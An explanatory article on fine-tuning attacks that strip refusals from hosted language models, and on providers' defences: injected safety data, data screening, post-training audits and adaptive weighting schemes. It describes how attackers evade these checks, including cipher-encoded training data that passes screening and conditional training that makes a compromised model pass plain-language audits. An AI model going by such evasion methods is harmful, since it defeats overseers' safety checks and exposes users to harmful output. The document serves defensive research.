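# Fine-tuning attacks designed to survive provider-injected safety data

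## How providers add safety data to a customer's fine-tuning job

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task or style of answer. AI companies sell this as a service: the customer uploads examples, and the company trains a copy of its own model on them and hosts the result. The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) never leave the company's servers. According to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such customisation by January 2024 or had announced plans for it.

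The models that customers fine-tune normally refuse some requests, such as those for working malware, because their developers trained them on examples of refusals and then on human ratings that favoured refusing. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour because it changes the same weights that refusals depend on. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's public fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

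One countermeasure is for the provider to inject safety data into every customer's job, in the form of harmful requests each paired with a refusal. A hostile customer who wants a model that doesn't refuse then has to find training data that removes refusals despite these examples.

### One job, from upload to hosted model

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how a job normally runs. The customer prepares a file in which each line holds one example conversation, with a user's message and the answer the model should give. The file needs at least ten lines, and OpenAI recommends starting with fifty good ones. The customer then picks a base model and starts the job with that file. The job takes minutes or hours, depending on the size of the data. When it finishes, OpenAI returns an identifier for the new model, which the customer uses in requests in place of a standard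 model's name.

A provider that injects safety data would add it after the customer uploads their file and before training starts. The provider would probably screen the file for harmful content first (data screening), then shuffle its own examples of refusals into the customer's data, train on the combined data, and test the resulting model for harmful behaviour before releasing it (a post-training audit). The customer would not see the added examples, and the job would look much the same to them with or without the injected data.

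This division of labour, in which the customer controls the data and the provider controls the training, sets the threat model (what an attacker is assumed able to do). Qi and colleagues assume an attacker who may upload any training data but must accept the vendor's training algorithm and never sees the weights. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), uses the same threat model and adds that the provider may filter or alter the uploaded file. Real services give customers slightly more control. The request form in Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* has an optional field for training settings, and OpenAI's service let Qi and colleagues choose only the number of passes over the data. The provider still chooses the training method. Microsoft, for example, uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of parameters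 in place of the whole model.

In most of this work, the attacker wants a capable model that no longer refuses. Huang and colleagues describe another motive, in which a customer corrupts the model and then draws harmful answers from the provider's servers to get the provider into legal trouble. They also include customers who unknowingly upload harmful examples, which they consider the more common case.

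In the survey's account, the provider wants the hosted model to stay safe after training on the customer's data and to do the customer's task about as well as it would have with no defence. The second aim is why a provider cannot just add refusals until they far outnumber the customer's examples. It also helps explain why providers do not usually repeat their full safety training after each job, since doing so could undo what the customer paid for. The safety training sets are also large enough to make repeating it too expensive. Mixing in a modest number of refusals is a cheap compromise, and the survey assumes that the provider already has harmful questions with safe answers.

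### The mixed objective

Qi and colleagues write ordinary fine-tuning as a search for the change in weights that minimises the sum, over all training examples, of

−log p(answer | prompt)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the uploaded answer, given the uploaded prompt. This quantity, the loss, is close to zero when the model would almost certainly produce that answer, and it grows without limit as the answer becomes less probable.

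Suppose a job holds n_c examples from the customer and n_s from the provider. The mixing rate m is the provider's share of the total, n_s / (n_c + n_s), so 250 refusals added to 1,000 customer examples give m = 0.2. Write L_customer for the average loss on the customer's examples and L_safety for the average loss on the injected ones. The average over the whole file is then

L = (1 − m) · L_customer + m · L_safety

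The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give the customer's answers. The second falls as it becomes more likely to refuse the specific harmful requests in the provider's safety data. Neither term measures harmfulness, so learning a harmful answer from the customer's file lowers the loss just as learning a good translation does.

The weight m counts examples, but the log-probability of an answer adds up over all its words. A refusal is often two sentences long, while a compliant answer can run to a page. Unless the provider's training code averages the log-probability within each example, the refusals carry less weight than m suggests.

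The larger difficulty shows up in a small calculation. Imagine that one harmful request occurs in both parts of the file, with total weight a on a compliant answer and total weight b on a refusal. If q is the probability that the model complies, and if complying and refusing are the only two outcomes, the loss on that request is

−a · log q − b · log(1 − q)

and its minimum lies at q = a / (a + b). Equal weights leave the model complying half the time. Here the mixing rate does real work, because the two answers compete for the same probability.

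If the wording or layout of one copy is changed so that the model can tell the two apart, the competition disappears. The loss on each version can then approach zero separately, and a model can minimise L by refusing one version and answering the other. Capacity is not an obstacle either, because networks of this size can fit almost any set of data points, including randomly labelled ones, as Qi and colleagues note.

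So the mixed objective constrains the model only on the inputs in the file. On other inputs, the outcome depends on generalisation, the tendency of a trained model to carry a behaviour over to inputs it has not seen. Refusals generalise, which is why a few hundred of them can be useful, but compliance with harmful requests generalises too. The ten harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used did not overlap with the test requests, and Huang and colleagues report that as a model fits harmful training examples, its loss also drops on harmful examples it never saw.

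Sorting possible inputs by two properties shows the gap in this defense. A request is harmful or harmless, and its format (wording, layout and encoding) matches either the safety data or the customer's data.

| | Safety-data format | Customer's format |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | The injected refusals teach the model to refuse | No injected examples; the result depends on how far refusals generalise, and on any harmful examples the customer supplied |
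| **Harmless request** | Usually no examples; refusals may spill over and make the model decline requests it should answer | The customer's ordinary task examples |

The safety data covers harmful requests in its own format but leaves those in the customer's format to chance or to the customer. When the two formats are the same, the outcome depends on relative weights, much as in the calculation above. When they differ, the customer controls how much, because the customer writes the data.

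### Where the method came from

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* to address a different problem, which was that developers had trained openly available models to follow instructions but never to refuse. They took 2,000 hostile questions from a public collection, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies (mostly refusals), reviewed the replies by hand, and reworded the questions as instructions. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions, a mixing rate of about 0.5% to 9%, and used the data to train LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and a Falcon model with 7 billion.

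Without safety data, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples began to reduce harmfulness, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The added examples hardly changed the model's general ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, it scored 77.16 with no safety data and 77.09 with 2,000 examples.

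With 2,000 safety examples, the model also showed exaggerated caution on more than half of 50 harmless questions that merely resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. The set is small, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. This is the spillover in the lower left cell of the table. A provider who raises m to resist attackers will annoy honest customers at some point, though Bianchi and colleagues did not test beyond 2,000 examples to find out how badly.

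They also found the format gap with no attacker involved. A model trained on the hostile prompts in their original form, as questions, complied with harmful instructions more often than a model trained on the prompts reworded as instructions. A half-and-half mixture did about as well as instructions alone. Part of the protection failed to carry over from questions to instructions, even though the language and the surrounding template stayed the same. The result shows that refusals weaken after a small change in the prompts, but leaves open what happens after a larger one.

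The experiment says little about how the method would work in a fine-tuning service, because the 20,000 ordinary instructions were not an attempt to remove refusals and the base models had no safety training for fine-tuning to undo. Bianchi and colleagues also expected that expert attackers would get past their models. Qi and colleagues soon tried the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that was already aligned. The added refusals made it less harmful but did not restore its original safety.

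### Counting harmful responses

Most of the evidence on attacks and defences is based on the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Papers also call it the attack success rate or the harmfulness rate, and how they measure it varies considerably.

Qi and colleagues wrote 330 test requests, thirty for each of eleven categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the model's reply to each request from 1 to 5, using the policy and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that score 5. A reply that scores 4 is not safe either, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the other 80% of replies were safe. The researchers switched off random variation in the model's output, so the rate does not show what a user would get by asking the same question many times.

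Huang and colleagues use a classifier, a smaller model trained to label each reply as harmful or harmless, and report the share it labels harmful. Bianchi and colleagues' main result is an average score rather than a rate. They trained a model on human ratings from 0 to 4 and averaged its scores, then checked the pattern against OpenAI's content-moderation tool, taking the highest score across its categories. Their scoring model was trained only on hostile conversations and had a known tendency to mark ordinary helpful answers as harmful.

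All this makes comparisons between papers unreliable, and the baseline can vary even within one paper. Qi and colleagues measured the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0%, 1.8%, 4.5% and 5.5% on the same requests, changing only the system prompt, the standing instruction placed ahead of each conversation. A gap of three or four points between two studies may therefore mean nothing, but a jump from 2% to 89% under a fixed system prompt is a real change.

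The format of the test requests also matters. If they are in plain language, a low rate of harmful responses is evidence only about harmful requests in plain language. A provider that draws its test requests and its safety data from the same source will be testing the kind of request its safety data already covers.

### What providers say they do

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any large commercial service mixes in safety data. The safeguards that OpenAI and Microsoft document are filtering the training data beforehand and testing the model after training.

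OpenAI says in *Safety checks*, a page for developers, that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category of harm, such as violence, self-harm or advice on committing illegal acts, has a fixed pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail. OpenAI also screens uploads. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer quotes the rejection notice "unsafe training file", insists that the file was clean, and complains that nobody at the company has explained what triggers the block.

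Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud, gives a fuller account in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, it checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and fails the job if any of it exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model, as it does when testing its base models, and blocks deployment if harmful output exceeds an acceptable rate. Customers cannot adjust these thresholds. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft evaluates the partly trained model before the customer can deploy it.

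Both companies tell the customer which categories failed, and Microsoft does not charge for a job that it blocks. Honest customers need this information to repair their data, but an attacker can also use it to decide what to change before the next attempt.

Neither company lists injected safety data among these safeguards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) likewise credits OpenAI and Microsoft with filtering the content of the training file and evaluating the finished model. It groups adding safety data with other proposals for changing the training process, and cites academic work for it. Qi and colleagues recommended in 2023 that closed services mix in mandatory safety data, but no statement by OpenAI or Microsoft in these documents shows that either did so.

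Silence is weak evidence, because a provider might add refusals to every job and prefer not to tell attackers. The documents of two companies also don't show what Google, Amazon or the smaller sellers do. An auditor or regulator therefore has to ask each provider directly whether it adds refusals, at what mixing rate, and in which formats.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Qi and colleagues used in their commercial experiments, will happen on 23 October 2026. Microsoft, by contrast, announced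 more training regions and new tools for its fine-tuning customers in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The risk is therefore shifting between providers, and a result obtained on OpenAI's old service is still relevant to any provider that accepts training data from strangers.

### Four ways around the refusals

Researchers have studied four strategies by which a hostile customer can make injected safety data ineffective. The simplest is to raise the harmful share, the proportion of the customer's own examples that teach harmful behaviour, until those examples outweigh the provider's refusals. The second is to encode the harmful content or lay it out oddly, which hides it from data screening and creates a format gap between it and the safety data. The third is to upload harmless-looking examples that a content filter would not flag but that still weaken refusals. The fourth is to train conditional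 behaviour, which appears only when the input contains a particular cue, so that the model refuses in the format of the safety data and complies outside it.

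## Raising the number of harmful examples

In the simplest of these attacks, the harmful examples are written in plain language, so data screening can find them. If they pass screening, they directly counteract the injected refusals, and the outcome depends largely on how many there are of each.

### Harmful examples per refusal

Let h be the harmful share and m the mixing rate. In a finished file of N examples, the customer supplies (1 − m)·N, of which (1 − m)·h·N are harmful, and the provider supplies m·N refusals. Dividing the harmful examples by the refusals gives

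r = (1 − m) · h / m

so r is the number of harmful examples for every refusal. Take a provider that mixes at 10%. If 1% of the customer's examples are harmful, r = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.09, which is about eleven refusals for each harmful example. If half of them are harmful, r = 4.5.

If every example weighs the same, the earlier formula for the probability of complying, a / (a + b), becomes r / (1 + r), or 8% at r = 0.09 and 82% at r = 4.5. This is a rough guide at best, because it treats all harmful requests as one and doesn't account for the model having refused most of them before fine-tuning began.

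The provider chooses m without knowing h. Rearranging the formula gives m = h / (h + r). To hold r at 0.09 when half of a customer's file is harmful, the provider would need a mixing rate of 85%, or about 5,600 refusals for every 1,000 customer examples. Keeping r at or below 1 for any file requires a rate of 50%. Under either policy, an honest customer, with h near zero, would get a model that refuses reasonable requests.

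A provider can estimate h by screening the data, but the estimate will be too low if the screen misses harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's moderation tool in 2023, it flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. A provider relying on that tool would have put h at about a fifth of its true value. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, flagged all 100, so a better screen was already possible, at a higher cost per example.

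### A fixed number of refusals or a fixed rate

A provider could add the same number of refusals to every job, or keep the mixing rate constant and let the number grow with the job. The table shows both policies for three invented jobs. Training cost is relative to a job with no safety data. It assumes that all examples cost the same, which overstates the overhead because refusals are short.

| Customer's job | 500 refusals in every job | Mixing rate of 10% |
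|---|---|---|
| 10 examples, all harmful | r = 0.02; 51 times the cost | 1 refusal, r = 10; 1.1 times the cost |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | r = 0.2; 1.5 times the cost | 111 refusals, r = 0.9; 1.1 times the cost |
| 50,000 examples, 10% harmful | r = 10; 1.01 times the cost | 5,556 refusals, r = 0.9; 1.1 times the cost |

The fixed number adds almost nothing to the cost of a large job but protects it badly, because r grows in step with the size of the file. The fixed rate has a predictable cost and keeps r constant as the job grows, but it adds only a single refusal to a tiny job. Tiny jobs are a concern because OpenAI accepts files of ten lines, and ten harmful examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

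Combining the two policies, with a minimum number of refusals and a mixing rate that applies above that minimum, closes both gaps in principle. But with a minimum of 500, an honest customer who uploads fifty product descriptions receives a model fine-tuned on ten times as many refusals as product descriptions. Neither policy limits h. At a mixing rate of 10%, an entirely harmful file has r = 9 at any size.

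### What parity achieved on GPT-3.5 Turbo

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested how well safety examples counteract harmful ones when GPT-3.5 Turbo is fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. They took 100 harmful requests with harmful answers from a public collection that Anthropic had gathered by having people provoke its models, and checked by hand that each one was harmful. They fine-tuned the model on these examples combined with 0, 10, 50 or 100 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. GPT-4 then scored the replies to the same 330 test requests as before, on which the original model's harmfulness rate was 1.8%.

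| Refusals added to 100 harmful examples | Mixing rate | r | Rate predicted by r / (1 + r) | Measured harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | no refusals | 100% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 9% | 10 | 91% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 33% | 2 | 67% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 23.0% |

The refusals reduced harmful responses more than the simple formula predicts, probably because the model already tended to refuse and a few examples were enough to reinforce that. Most of the reduction came from the first 50 refusals. The next 50 lowered the harmfulness rate by 3.4 points, about eleven of the 330 requests, which is small enough to be noise in an experiment that reports one figure per mixture. With equal numbers of refusals and harmful examples, the rate was still more than ten times its level before fine-tuning. The average harmfulness score, on a 1-to-5 scale, fell from 4.82 to 2.00, compared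 with 1.13 before fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues expected this shortfall for two reasons. OpenAI had aligned the original model with human ratings as well, whereas the added safety data only gave the model refusals to imitate. The original alignment also used thousands or even millions of safety examples, so in their view a hundred refusals restore only part of the safety that the harmful examples removed.

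Length may explain some of the shortfall, since long harmful answers outweigh short refusals even when there are equal numbers of each. The refusals and the harmful examples also came from different collections, so the model may have learned to refuse one style of request more firmly than the other. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Testing more than 100 refusals would have helped, although the rate also leveled off at around 20% when the same researchers mixed up to 1,000 refusals into harmless instructions.

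When the training data contained no refusals, the number of harmful examples had little effect. The rate stayed between 87.0% and 91.8% with ten, fifty and a hundred examples. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, the rate was lower with ten examples, at 50.0%, but it reached 80% with fifty and stayed there with a hundred.

### Dose curves on newer models

All the customer's examples in that experiment were harmful. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) varied the harmful share, using Llama 3 8B, a later open model from Meta. They first gave the base model safety training on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 customer examples, a mix of school maths problems and harmful examples, and used a classifier to label its replies to 1,000 harmful test requests.

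| Harmful share of the customer's data | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model, no safety data in the job | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| Safety-trained model, refusals mixed into the job | 1.0% | 6.4% | 30.9% | 53.7% |
| Base model, trained once on customer and safety data together | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 15.7% |

Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data cut the harmful-response rate by about 60% when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, but by only a quarter when half of it was, a share that makes the customer's hostility more obvious.

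The paper sets the amount of safety data equal to the size of the customer's job. If that rule also covers the runs in the middle row, the mixing rate was 50% and r equalled h, so the rate was 53.7% at r = 0.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 23.0% at r = 1. The two experiments used different models, judges and training methods, so a value of r that looks safe for one model can't be assumed safe for another. Within a single set-up, a higher r reliably means a less safe model.

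The bottom row shows a base model with no previous safety training, trained once on the customer's data and 1,000 safety examples. Surprisingly, it ended up much safer than a model that had already learned to refuse. Ham and colleagues argue that safety training moves the weights to a poor starting point for learning anything else. The base model also did better on the maths. A company selling access to a finished model may find this result hard to use, because going back to the base model means giving up everything else that later training added.

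They also found that the customer's data and the safety data conflict more often as the share of harmful examples rises. At each training step, they compared the weight update computed from the customer's data with the one computed from the safety data. The two updates pointed in opposing directions in 35% of measurements when the customer's data was clean and in 46% when half of it was harmful.

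Stronger safety training before the fine-tuning job helps when the share of harmful examples is low, but much less when it is high. At a 10% harmful share, the rate was 16.2% with 10,000 examples of prior safety training and 48.1% with 1,000. At a 50% share, the rates were 71.3% and 79.8%.

The height of these curves varies so much between laboratories that no single one should guide a provider. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) both report results for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With no defence during fine-tuning, the harmful-response rate was 61.7% in the first paper and 36.3% in the second. The two groups used different test requests and batch sizes, which may explain some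 of the gap.

### More refusals do not always help

These experiments treat all refusals as equally effective. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) questioned this in *DataRx*, where they mixed random examples from three public safety datasets into the training data for seven ordinary tasks, using three open models. The added data made some combinations of dataset, task and model much safer, hardly changed others, and made some less safe.

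To find out why, they sorted harmful requests by whether the model already refused them and used the same stock refusal as the training answer for every request. In all three models, training on requests the model had previously answered lowered the harmful-response rate more than training on those it already refused, because a model learns little from a refusal it would have given anyway.

Zhang and colleagues then built a finer measure, which compared the model's internal activity on each candidate example's reference refusal with its activity on its own answer. They ranked highest the examples where the reference looked much more like a refusal than the model's answer did. With safety data equal to 1% of the task data, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average rate of 59.23% when they picked the examples at random and 13.70% when they picked them by this ranking.

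These tests used harmless task data, so they don't show how carefully chosen refusals would hold up against harmful examples added deliberately. They do show that two providers with the same mixing rate can offer very different protection, which an auditor who asks only for the rate will miss.

### Whether the count or the share decides

Raising the harmful share of a fine-tuning job of fixed size also raises the number of harmful examples, so most dose curves can't show which of the two matters. The distinction affects screening, because a provider that looks for files with a high harmful share would miss a large file with a low share but many harmful examples.

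Several results suggest that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the job. Ham and colleagues kept the harmful share at 10% and increased the job from 1,000 examples to 2,500, which raised the number of harmful examples from 100 to 250. With no safety data in the job, the harmful-response rate rose from 16.2% to 63.2%. They measured a slightly lower rate, 57.3%, with 300 harmful examples in a job of 1,000, although the harmful share was three times as large. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models became less safe as the job grew, with the harmful share held at 20%.

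Hu and colleagues' figures for Booster, a defence that prepares the model before the customer's job begins, allow a closer comparison because three pairs of their jobs contain the same number of harmful examples in files of different sizes.

| Harmful examples | Job of 1,000 examples | Job with a 10% harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% harmful: 4.8% | 500 examples: 3.8% |
| 150 | 15% harmful: 14.2% | 1,500 examples: 20.1% |
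| 200 | 20% harmful: 25.5% | 2,000 examples: 33.6% |

The rate in the right-hand column rises almost ninefold, whereas it would stay flat if the share decided the outcome. At 150 and 200 harmful examples, the file with the smaller share produced the less safe model.

Adding harmless maths problems does not counteract the harmful examples, because only refusals teach the model to refuse. A larger file also means more training steps, and each step moves the model a little further from its original weights, which could explain why the larger jobs were worse with the same number of harmful examples. The main experiments in these papers change the file size and the number of steps together, so that explanation remains a guess.

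Evidence that the share of harmful examples matters comes mostly from very small fine-tuning jobs. Training on ten harmful examples alone raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate to 88.8%, while training on 100 harmful examples mixed with 900 maths problems raised Llama 3 8B's to only 16.2%. Diluting the harmful examples seems likely to weaken the attack somewhat, but the two models had different safety training and were scored by different judges, so the comparison is loose.

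Whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters more depends partly on how the provider mixes in refusals. When Ham and colleagues added refusals in proportion to the size of the job, the rate at a 10% harmful share went from 6.6% to 9.8%, 17.4% and 11.3% as the job grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples. The 17.4% had a spread of almost ten points, so there is little trend. With the mixing rate fixed, r depends on the share of harmful examples and not on their number, so the provider has to worry about the share. The number matters more when the provider adds no refusals or adds the same number to every job.

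### Defences that adapt to an unknown dose

Since the provider can't know h in advance, several groups have tried to make training adapt to the harmful examples in the customer's data. The most common approach is to weight each customer example and lower the weight if the example looks suspicious.

Hu and colleagues' Bayesian Data Scheduler trains on the refusals at full weight and on the customer's examples at adjustable weights that add up to one. At each step, an example's weight falls if its loss is above the weighted average for the customer's file and rises if it is below. Because the model is also learning to refuse, harmful answers stay improbable and keep a high loss, so they lose weight, while harmless examples become easier to predict and gain weight. The comparison with the average is essential, because when the researchers made the weights depend on the size of the loss alone,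 the weights of harmless and harmful examples all fell, and the model learned little of the customer's task.

With 1,000 customer examples and 1,000 refusals, the scheduler kept Llama 2 7B's harmful-response rate between 1.1% and 1.8%, whatever share of the customer examples was harmful. Booster's rate reached 40.6% when 30% were harmful. The scheduler's rate was still 1.7% with only 100 refusals, and between 0.9% and 1.2% for jobs of 500 to 2,000 examples, with accuracy on the customer's task about the same as without the defence. Hu and colleagues also trained a small network to assign the weights. When they reused it on a different customer task without retraining, the rate was 2.8%. Reusing the network saves the provider from learning new weights for every job.

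By contrast, Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, went from 0.9% to 39.1% as the harmful share rose from 0% to 20%. Hu's group attributes the increase to Lisa's lack of any down-weighting, so the safety data would have to grow with the harmful share, which the provider doesn't know. Other methods project each update away from directions that would disturb the original refusals.

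Nguyen and colleagues compute the weights differently. For each customer example, they take

s = log p(customer's answer | prompt) − log p(stock refusal | prompt)

and give more weight, within each batch of examples that the model processes together, to those with a higher s. A model that still prefers to refuse a request gives it a low s, so the example has little influence. This only works while the model keeps its refusals, so they also change the safety training that comes before the job. One change makes the loss on harmful examples nearly flat around the starting weights, so that those examples produce only small updates at first. Another trains the model to go on refusing after a simulated harmful update.

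In tests on Llama 2 7B with maths problems, the full method kept the rate between 0.95% and 1.29% for harmful shares up to 25%, while under ordinary fine-tuning it rose from 2.05% to 27.85%. At a 20% harmful share, the flatter starting point brought the rate from 23.9% to 13.0%, the weights to 4.4%, and the practice at refusing to 1.2%. A provider that adopted only the weights would therefore get much but not all of the benefit.

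The weights in each batch add up to one, which is a weakness when the share of harmful examples is high. If every example in a batch is harmful, the harmful examples still share the full weight. The main tests go no higher than a 25% harmful share, at which most of a batch is still harmless. Hu's group did test an entirely harmful file, and its method has the advantage that refusals are always present in training.

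Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, leave the examples' weights alone and adjust how far the model may move. Their loss is

(1 − β) · L_customer + β · D

where D measures how much the model's outputs differ from those of the original safe model. A risk estimate raises β when the current data looks harmful and lowers it when the data looks ordinary. The estimate comes either from a second language model that grades the outputs or from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity before it writes anything.

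After training on 300 harmful examples, five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters had rates of about 97% without the defence and between 1.67% and 9.06% with it. Two of the models had rates of 5.00% and 8.72% before fine-tuning, so the defence kept them close to their starting points. Constrained fine-tuning, an existing method that does not adjust its constraint to estimated risk, already brought the same models to between 4.33% and 14.0%, and the adaptive defence improved on it by zero to eight percentage points. The adaptive defence also depends on the accuracy of its risk estimate. Goel and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that the loss in performance is at most proportional to the estimator's average error.

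A provider can also remove suspect examples. When Ham and colleagues filtered the customer's data with a trained safety classifier and mixed in refusals, the harmful-response rate was 1.0% or 1.1% at every share of harmful examples from 0% to 50%. Their own filter, which uses a second model trained to refuse, caught at least 99.9% of harmful examples. It also removed 2% of the harmless maths problems and 23% of the harmless examples from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions similar to the data a customer would use to build a general assistant.

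Other defences also did worse on general instructions than on maths. The method of Nguyen and colleagues left a rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval and 1.2% on maths, although those runs involved far more passes over the data. In tests by Ham's group, mixing in refusals left 33.0% on AlpacaEval and 6.6% on maths. A likely reason is that a request for advice or an essay resembles a harmful request far more than a sum does, so learning to answer such requests carries over to harmful ones. The Bayesian scheduler held the rate to 2.3% on the same kind of data, the lowest among the defences that don't discard examples.

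The groups led by Ham, Hu and Nguyen took both the customer's harmful examples and the test requests from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with labelled answers. Ham's and Hu's groups took the refusals from it too. Their low rates were therefore measured with harmful customer data that closely resembles the provider's safety data, which makes harmful examples about as easy to recognise as they can be. Hu's group also reports rates of about 1% against harmful data from outside BeaverTails.

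## Harmful content in ciphers and unusual formats

In tests, injected safety data worked best against plain harmful examples when those examples resembled the provider's refusals. An encoded example shares almost no surface features with a plain-language refusal, so the injected refusals may do little to counteract it. Data screening may also be unable to decode it.

### Reading further than refusing

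Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered an explanation for why safety training can fail on unusual formats, which they called mismatched generalisation. They studied prompting, not fine-tuning. A language model first trains on a huge and varied body of text, from which it picks up abilities nobody set out to teach, such as reading some common encodings. Safety training comes later and covers a much narrower range of inputs, so the model can follow instructions in formats that its refusals don't cover.

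"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested models from spring 2023 on 32 harmful requests drawn from safety testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. In plain wording, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. When the requests were encoded in Base64, the figures rose to 34% and 38%. Both models still refused more than half of the encoded requests, so refusals did carry over to some extent. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, but 91% of its replies were unclear because it couldn't make sense of the input. A model loses this kind of protection as it gets better at reading the format.

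The percentages are out of date, since developers have had three years to train against that encoding. The mechanism matters more in a fine-tuning service, where a customer's data can teach the model formats that the base model could not read. An encoded harmful request falls in the upper right cell of the two-by-two table, and a hostile customer can fill that cell with examples of compliance. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that encoded training data can pass OpenAI's data screening and produce a version of GPT-4 that answers encoded harmful requests.

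### Why plain-language refusals may not help

Compliance and refusal stop competing once the model can tell two copies of a request apart. With weight a on an encoded copy that the customer answers and weight b on a plain copy that the provider refuses, the loss is

−a · log q_e − b · log(1 − q_p)

where q_e and q_p are the probabilities of complying with the encoded copy and the plain one. The minimum lies at q_e = 1 and q_p = 0, whatever a and b are. The mixing rate has dropped out of the answer. A provider who doubles the refusals gets a model that refuses plain requests more firmly, but the best-fitting model still answers the encoded ones. The refusals can lower q_e only by generalising, and the customer's encoded examples work against that.

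Halawi and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing GPT-4 fine-tuned on encoded harmful data with and without refusals in the same job.

| Training data | Harmful responses to encoded requests | Harmful responses to plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded harmful data and refusals | 99.4% | 0% |
| Encoded harmful data only | 99.2% | 7.7% |

The refusals did not protect against encoded requests, and they removed the one symptom that a plain-language test could have detected. Injected safety data might therefore make a compromised model look safer in the provider's post-training audit. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports the same pattern across several attacks on OpenAI's models, which looked relatively safe until they were tested in the attack's own format.

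The comparison still does not test provider-injected data, because Halawi and colleagues wrote the refusals themselves and could fit them to their harmful examples. A provider would choose its refusals without knowing what the customer intended. The claim that a provider's plain-language refusals would leave encoded compliance intact is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn the cipher that GPT-4 learned. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reproduced the effect on two open models with 14 and 31 billion parameters, so providers can't assume that only the largest models are at risk.

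Harmful content can also be hidden without a cipher. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), researchers embedded it in otherwise harmless training samples. Ordinary fine-tuning on these samples produced harmful-response rates of up to 83.3% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers' modified training method, DR-SFT, reduced the rate to 1–3% in several configurations, while the models did about as well at the customer's task.

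### A benchmark built from fine-tuned models

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) proposes that providers monitor the fine-tuned model while customers use it. Youstra and colleagues built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to measure this defence. They mention adding safety data as another option but did not test it.

The benchmark consists largely of fine-tuned copies of one model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, each trained on a different dataset. It uses a large model because smaller ones reasoned badly in cipher, and an open one because researchers can see its internal activity. The harmless copies represent honest customers. Some learned general question-answering, others learned about proteins, and others learned to imitate a stronger model's answers. For each harmless copy, the benchmark includes prompts that test the intended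 task and a separate set of harmful requests.

The hostile copies cover seven ciphers. Some produce visibly scrambled text, and others hide the message in text that reads like ordinary English. The researchers dropped two ciphers that were more secure because the model could not produce encoded harmful answers with them. That is mildly reassuring about 2025 models, but the researchers expect later models to learn harder ciphers.

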